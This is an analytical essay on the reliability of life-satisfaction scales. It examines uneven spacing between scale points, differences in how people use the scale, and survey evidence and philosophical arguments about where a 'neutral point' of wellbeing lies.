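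### What mild distortions do to published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied these limits to the 28,522 coefficients estimated in their 73 replicated papers, all from leading economics journals. For each coefficient, they searched for the relabelling closest to linear that would reverse its sign. About 60% of the signs can be reversed if any relabelling is allowed, and about 25% if C stays in the plausible range, up to about 0.2. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the signs are wrong, because they searched for the most damaging pattern of gaps. Most of the coefficients are also for control variables, and the papers didn't print them.

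Plausible relabellings reverse almost none of the results that the papers discuss and that were significant at the 5% level, but they remove statistical significance more often. About 85% of the coefficients with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under plausible relabellings. Of those with p-values below 0.001, 95% remain significant at the 5% level under any relabelling.

The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. Nine of the papers estimate the effects of both unemployment and household income. Dividing the unemployment effect by the income effect measures how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. The average ratio ranges from −2 to −5 under plausible relabellings. Because these studies use the logarithm of income, a ratio of −2 means that income would have to rise about sevenfold to compensate, and a ratio of −5 means about 148-fold.

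The range can be narrower in a large dataset. Using Gallup data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimate that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to offset unemployment if the scale is linear. If C is allowed to reach 0.2, the estimate ranges from $186,000 to $312,000.

Plant's claim that small departures rarely matter therefore holds up well for the direction of an effect, but poorly for its size relative to another effect. This seriously limits WELLBYs, which are mainly useful for comparing the sizes of effects. If each step on the scale is 20% larger than the one before, moving someone from 7 to 8 is worth about 2.5 times as much as moving someone from 2 to 3.

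### The same number from different people

C measures how unevenly a person spaces the numbers, but not whether their 6 means the same as someone else's or as their own 6 ten years ago.

People may change what the numbers mean as their lives change, which researchers call scale norming. Plant gives the example of Sam, who answers 8, has a serious accident, and answers 8 again two years later. Sam may have recovered his earlier level of happiness, or he may now use 10 for a lower level of happiness than before. Plant thinks large shifts of this kind are unlikely, and cites an analysis by Kaiser of about 75,000 people who rated their lives in successive years and also said whether their lives had improved. About 6,000 contradicted their own ratings. Even if changes in scale use explained every contradiction, the estimated effect of any factor studied, such as income or unemployment, would not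 change sign. But this test would miss anyone whose scale shifted without producing a contradiction.

*What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, by Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, reports interviews with 100 people in the UK about how they chose their answers. Many didn't use the top of the scale, major shocks seemed to change what the numbers meant to people, and few described their use of the scale as linear. The last finding is hard to reconcile with the 36% who told Kaiser and Lepinteur that they had meant to use equal steps. This may be because people don't think about spacing until a researcher shows them a line and asks about it.

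In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured differences in how people use the scale by asking calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale. Among about 3,350 online workers, these differences were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such characteristics explain very little of the variation in C. Both findings can be true, because one group could give higher numbers than another while spacing them just as evenly.

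Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some respondents use only part of the scale, rounding to a few prominent numbers, and that less educated people are more likely to do so. As a result, earlier studies underestimated the benefits of education and income. Rounding could also distort a count of people below a fixed level, for instance if people who would otherwise answer 4 choose 5.

Comparisons between countries look especially weak. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares country rankings from three large international surveys and two questions, one about life satisfaction and one that asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. The correlations between the rankings range from 0.23 to 0.94. The lowest correlation is between surveys more than a decade apart, so real changes may explain part of the disagreement. But in one 2023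 survey that asked the same people both questions, the correlation was only 0.59. Egypt, for example, ranked near the top for satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder.

The same country can get very different results from the same question in different surveys, so cultural differences in how people use numbers can't fully explain the variation in scores. African countries averaged 1.8 points higher on life satisfaction in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup World Poll. A gap that large could greatly change how many people fall below any fixed score. The factors associated with satisfaction within countries appear more stable than country rankings.

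### The bottom of the scale

The slider task can't locate a neutral point. Its ends are fixed at 0 and 10, so it measures each gap only as a share of the distance between them. People could place the sliders the same way whether they thought a life at 0 was barely worth living or much worse than nothing.

C also doesn't show whether the larger gaps are near the top or the bottom of the scale. If each step is 20% larger than the one below it, an answer of 5 is about 29% of the way from 0 to 10. If each step is 20% larger than the one *above* it, C is the same but 5 is about 71% of the way up. Suppose we knew that the neutral point was 5. It would take about two and a half lives at 0 to cancel out one life at 10 in the first case, but only one life at 0 to cancel out about two and a half lives at 10 in the second. Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge that their tests couldn't establish the exact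 form of the departure from linearity.

The data on departures are thinnest at low scores, where the few direct surveys put the neutral point. Most answers are between 7 and 10 in Germany and Australia, and between 4 and 7 on the British surveys' seven-point scale. Kaiser and Oswald say that a straight line fits moderately well "especially" in those ranges.

More answers at the bottom of the scale would give a better estimate of how often very dissatisfied people leave, but they wouldn't show where the neutral point is. Someone deciding whether to leave a job or a partner compares staying with the alternatives, such as another job or living alone. They may leave a good job for a better one, or stay in a terrible one because they have nowhere else to go.

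## Surveys: where people put the neutral point, and how many lives fall below it

A few researchers have asked people directly where the neutral point is, which data on departures can't show. Most of these surveys are small or unpublished, and the average answers range from 0.56 to 6.05 on a 0–10 scale.

### What researchers asked

Samuelsson and colleagues piloted two questions with people recruited online in the UK. Both used a scale from 0 ("extremely dissatisfied") to 10 ("extremely satisfied"). All 128 respondents said where they would put themselves if they were "just as satisfied as you were dissatisfied" with their life. The average was 5.30, and 69.5% answered exactly 5. The researchers also asked 79 of them at what level their life would "cease being worth living for you", leaving aside any effects on other people. The average was 1.26, about four points below the average for the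 first question.

A minority of high answers pulls that average up. The published percentages imply that 38 of the 79 respondents answered 0, 17 answered 1, 5 answered 2, 13 gave a higher number and 6 chose "other". To produce the reported average, the 13 high answers must average about 5. Without them, the overall average would be 0.45. Some of the 13 may think that a life at 5 isn't worth living, but others may have confused the question with the one about the midpoint. In an earlier trial with 24 people, so many gave very high answers that the researchers shortened the survey and simplified its wording.

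Answers of 0 are ambiguous too. A person who gives one might mean that life at 0 would not be worth living, or that life is worth living at every point on the scale. Respondents were also guessing about a state far from their own, since nobody in the pilot rated their own life at 0 or 1. The median respondent spent 12.5 seconds on the question.

The Happier Lives Institute has collected the other surveys it knows of. Peasgood and colleagues used time trade-offs, a method from health economics in which people choose between a longer life in a worse state and a shorter one in a better state. IDinsight, a research organisation, surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. The think tank Rethink Priorities ran two small pilots. Jamison and colleagues ran by far the largest survey, questioning 600 people in each of Brazil, China and the UK.

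| Survey | Question | Sample | Average (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Where would life cease being worth living? | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues (unpublished) | Time trade-offs | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| IDinsight | At what point on a ladder is life worse than dying? | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
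| Rethink Priorities (unpublished) | At what level would you prefer being alive to being dead? | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Rethink Priorities (unpublished) | What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |
| Jamison and colleagues (unpublished) | Comparing policies that save people from dying | 1,800, three countries | 2.39 |
| Jamison and colleagues (unpublished) | Comparing policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, three countries | 2.54 |

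The institute gives the average of these eight figures as 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. Both are poor estimates of the neutral point because they include the pilot's satisfaction midpoint, which measures something else. The 6.05 is also doubtful, since people may call a year unacceptable without thinking it worse than no year at all. Without these two figures, the simple average falls to 1.87 and the weighted average to 2.40, but 93% of the weight then comes from Jamison and colleagues' data.

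Jamison and colleagues surveyed a large sample but used a less suitable scale. Like the Rethink Priorities scale, it ran from 0 to 100 and mixed several ideas of wellbeing. The bottom of the Rethink Priorities scale, for example, combined pain, suffering and unhappiness, and the top combined pleasure, positive experience and happiness. Dividing the answers by 10 makes them look like life-satisfaction scores, but a 24 on such a scale needn't correspond to a 2.4 for life satisfaction.

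IDinsight's average leaves out about a third of respondents, who said that no life could be worse than death. Counting them as 0 would lower the average to about 0.37. But they didn't answer 0, and they may have been rejecting the idea of a neutral point altogether.

### Whether to take the answers at face value

Samuelsson and colleagues doubt that 1.3 is a valid estimate. People may not have ignored the effects of their life on others. They may have imagined a bad spell instead of a permanent state, because the question didn't say how long the low satisfaction would last. They may also have felt it was wrong to call a life "not worth living" unless it was truly miserable. All three problems would lower the answers, so the true neutral point could be higher than the survey suggests, though the 13 high answers may have raised the average.

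A yes-or-no version of the question did specify that satisfaction would stay at a given level "for the rest of your life". Only 49 people answered it, and each saw just one of six levels, so there were too few answers to analyse. The researchers don't plan to use this version again, which seems a pity because its wording removed one of the main ambiguities.

Even a better-worded survey can at most reveal people's beliefs and preferences about their own lives, as Samuelsson and colleagues point out. They suggest that researchers may need to choose a theory of wellbeing before they can say where its neutral point lies. If wellbeing is happiness, for instance, a person's opinion about when life stops being worth living could be mistaken. To reconcile the low answers with this theory, the Happier Lives Institute suggests that people may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy, on balance, at a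 life satisfaction of about 2. Researchers could test this by asking very dissatisfied people how they feel from day to day.

Some critics of the institute think it gives people's stated preferences too little weight. They have argued that a neutral point above 2 is indefensible, especially for evaluating aid to people who place it much lower themselves. The institute's researchers replied that there was too little evidence or theory to be confident of any figure. People with negative wellbeing might still want to live for their family or a cause, or because they expected their lives to improve.

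This reply explains how someone could want to live while below neutral. But suppose wellbeing is normally distributed with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the neutral point is 4. About 31% of people are then below neutral. If their wellbeing never changed, an analyst counting only WELLBYs would treat saving any of their lives as a harm, even if nearly all of them wanted to be saved. The analyst could avoid this by giving weight to their preference to live, but would then be counting something besides wellbeing.

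Medical decisions might provide a check on the surveys. If the neutral point were close to the average score, we would expect many patients to refuse life-saving treatment that would leave them a point or two less satisfied than before. Widespread acceptance would be evidence against a high neutral point, although patients also have reasons to accept treatment that are unrelated to their own wellbeing.

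### Continuing a life and starting one

A person can be below neutral now and still have good reason to go on living. To value extra years of life, the Happier Lives Institute adds up the expected distance from neutral in each future year:

Σ (Wₜ − N)(1 − δ)ᵗ,

where Wₜ is wellbeing in year t, N is the neutral point and δ is a discount rate. (The institute adds a separate term for the grief that other people avoid.) Suppose neutral is 4 and someone expects two years at 3 followed by ten years at 6. Without discounting, the sum is −2 + 20 = +18, so continuing is well worthwhile despite the two bad years.

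The value of a whole life also includes the past. If the neutral point is 4, someone who has lived for 40 years at 2 and expects ten more at 6 has a life worth continuing, since the future adds 20. But the whole life comes to −80 + 20 = −60, so it would be a mistake to infer from their wish to keep living that it was good for them to have been born. The reverse can happen at the end of a long and happy life, when the remaining months may be below neutral even though the life as a whole is far above it.

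Even with constant wellbeing, the two decisions could have different thresholds. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, placed zero wellbeing where a person is indifferent between suicide and continuing to live. The economist Partha Dasgupta objects that this ignores the badness of death. People may continue a miserable life because of religious prohibitions, fear of dying, loyalty to family or an evolved resistance to suicide. On his view, someone who is indifferent despite these reasons must be well below zero.

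Dasgupta proposes asking instead what kind of life we would be willing to create, considering only the interests of the person created. This avoids the fear of death, because the question doesn't involve ending a life. But the philosopher Christopher Cowie argues that the test is circular. To decide whether to create someone for their own sake, we would naturally ask whether their life would be good for them, which is what the test was meant to establish.

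Jamison and colleagues come closest to testing whether the public draws this distinction. Their average thresholds for saving people from dying and for saving them from non-existence differ by only 0.15 points. This is weak evidence that the two thresholds are the same, because "saving" someone from non-existence may lead respondents to imagine a person who already exists.

Some people reject any single neutral point because they think that death is never better for an existing person, however much that person suffers, but that it would be wrong to create someone who would suffer in the same way.

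### Where analysts put the neutral point

Layard and colleagues (2020) set the neutral point at 0. This is simple, but it means that extending a life never counts as a harm, even a life of constant agony. The many zeros in the pilot support this position only if those respondents meant that life was worth living all the way down the scale.

A neutral point of 5 has a clearer theoretical basis, because it equates neutral with the satisfaction midpoint. Samuelsson and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Diener and others as a possible example of this view. But psychologists often use "neutral point" to mean only the satisfaction midpoint. For example, *Developmental Assets Predictors of Life Satisfaction in Adolescents* uses a five-question scale scored from 5 to 35, where 20 is neutral because a respondent with that score is equally satisfied and dissatisfied.

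The main difficulty with a neutral point of 5 is that many people score lower. In the early 2020s, the national average was below 5 in more than 40 countries. Poor people surveyed by IDinsight in Ghana and Kenya rated their lives at 2.8 on average, according to a reader's comment on *New research on moral weights*. A neutral point of 5 would make the typical respondent's life much worse than nothing, yet those who named a threshold put it far below 5. The figure could still be right, but anyone who defends it needs to explain why these people are mistaken about their own lives.

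The Happier Lives Institute calls any neutral point between 0 and 5 arguably ad hoc, because it avoids both extremes without a theory to support it. That seems too harsh if wellbeing is life satisfaction and individuals set their own standards, because people's answers are then the right evidence. But those answers would support using each person's own threshold rather than the average of 1.26, which would misrepresent both the many who said 0 and the few who said about 5.

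There may also be no number on the scale that marks neutrality for everyone. *Global life satisfaction distribution* assumes a neutral point to estimate how many people have negative lives, but warns that the true one varies between countries and even between people. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks neutral is hard to place because the scale is relative. The pilot gives some evidence for this. When asked what 0 meant, 47.7% of respondents chose the least satisfied that any human could possibly be, while 33.6% chose the least satisfied that they personally could become. For someone with a secure and comfortable life, the second could be a much better state than the first.

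Present evidence makes it more plausible that people place the neutral point low on the life-satisfaction scale than at 5. Whether their beliefs determine the zero point of wellbeing depends on which theory of wellbeing is correct, and surveys can't establish that.

### A hundred invented answers

An invented population of 100 people shows how much depends on the choice of neutral point. The numbers of people giving each answer from 0 to 10 are, in order, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 14, 14, 22, 22, 8 and 6, and the average answer is 6.57.

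| Neutral point | People answering below it | People answering exactly that number | Total wellbeing, with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +657 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +457 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | +157 |
| 6.05 | 42 | 0 | +52 |

Moving the neutral point from 2 to 5 multiplies the count of people below it by seven. With the neutral point at 5, that count could be from 14 to 28, because people who answer 5 may be on either side of neutral.

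The headcount changes again if people have different thresholds. Suppose the 100 people's thresholds are spread like the numerical answers in the pilot, with the 13 high answers all set at 5, and are unrelated to their satisfaction. About 3 people would then be below their own neutral point. A shared threshold of 1.26 gives a similar count of 2, but about three-quarters of the people below their individual thresholds answer 2, 3 or 4, which is above the shared one.

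Total wellbeing also depends on how much wellbeing each step on the scale represents. With neutral at 5 and equal steps, the people above neutral contribute 186 points and those below subtract 29, which gives +157. If each point below 5 counts seven times as much as a point above it, the total is 186 − 203 = −17, even though the number of people below neutral is still 14.

This relabelling scores 0.25 on C, Kaiser and Lepinteur's index of uneven spacing, which is somewhat above their plausible range of up to about 0.2. The least uneven relabelling that reverses the total has a C of about 0.19, which is inside the range, but it treats 5 and 6 as equally good and 7 as barely better, which is hard to believe. If each step is instead 20% larger than the one above it, a smoother distortion that is also inside the range, the positive side is 3.7 times as large as the negative side. The total is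 probably positive in this example, but limits on C alone don't guarantee it.

With neutral at 2, uneven spacing hardly affects the sign of the total. The people above neutral contribute 460 points and those below subtract 3. A relabelling would need a C of at least about 0.54 to make the total negative, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found very few people above 0.5. A low neutral point therefore makes the sign of the total much more secure, but the count of people below neutral then depends on a few extreme answers.

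### Low scores in real surveys

Low scores are rarer in the UK than in the invented population. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) cites Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures showing that about 1% of respondents rated their life satisfaction below 2. If everyone shared a neutral point of 2, about 1% of UK adults would be below it, plus some of those who answer 2. If the neutral point were 5, the share would be between the 4.9% who answer 4 or less and the roughly 13% who answer 5 or less. With roughly 55 million adults in the UK, moving the neutral point from 2 to 5 would raise the number below it from about half a million to several million.

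The smallest of these figures is also the most sensitive to error. If one in 200 people whose true score is 2 or above chose 0 or 1 by mistake, they would make up about half of the 1%. Household surveys also miss many people in hospitals, care homes and prisons, some of whom may be among the least satisfied.

Researchers know least about the part of the scale where most surveys put the neutral point. *What is the public's social welfare function?* reports an August 2025 YouGov survey in which 2,068 British adults rated how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The questions started with the step from 2 to 3, because so few people report lower scores that respondents might struggle to imagine such lives. Anyone asked whether a life at 1 is worth living faces the same difficulty.

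Worldwide counts combine evidence that is even less compatible. The global distribution in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a book on wellbeing, comes from Gallup's ladder question, and a neutral point found on a satisfaction scale may not apply to the ladder. *Global life satisfaction distribution* uses national averages and standard deviations for 142 countries, so its estimate of how many people are in the lowest range depends on the assumed shape of each country's distribution.

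All these figures describe how satisfied people were when they answered, not their lives as a whole. A survey would find 1% of people below 2 if one person in a hundred spent their whole life there, but also if everyone spent one year in a hundred there and the rest at 8. In the second case, no whole life would be below neutral. Surveys that follow the same people for decades could help distinguish these cases, provided the least satisfied people kept answering.
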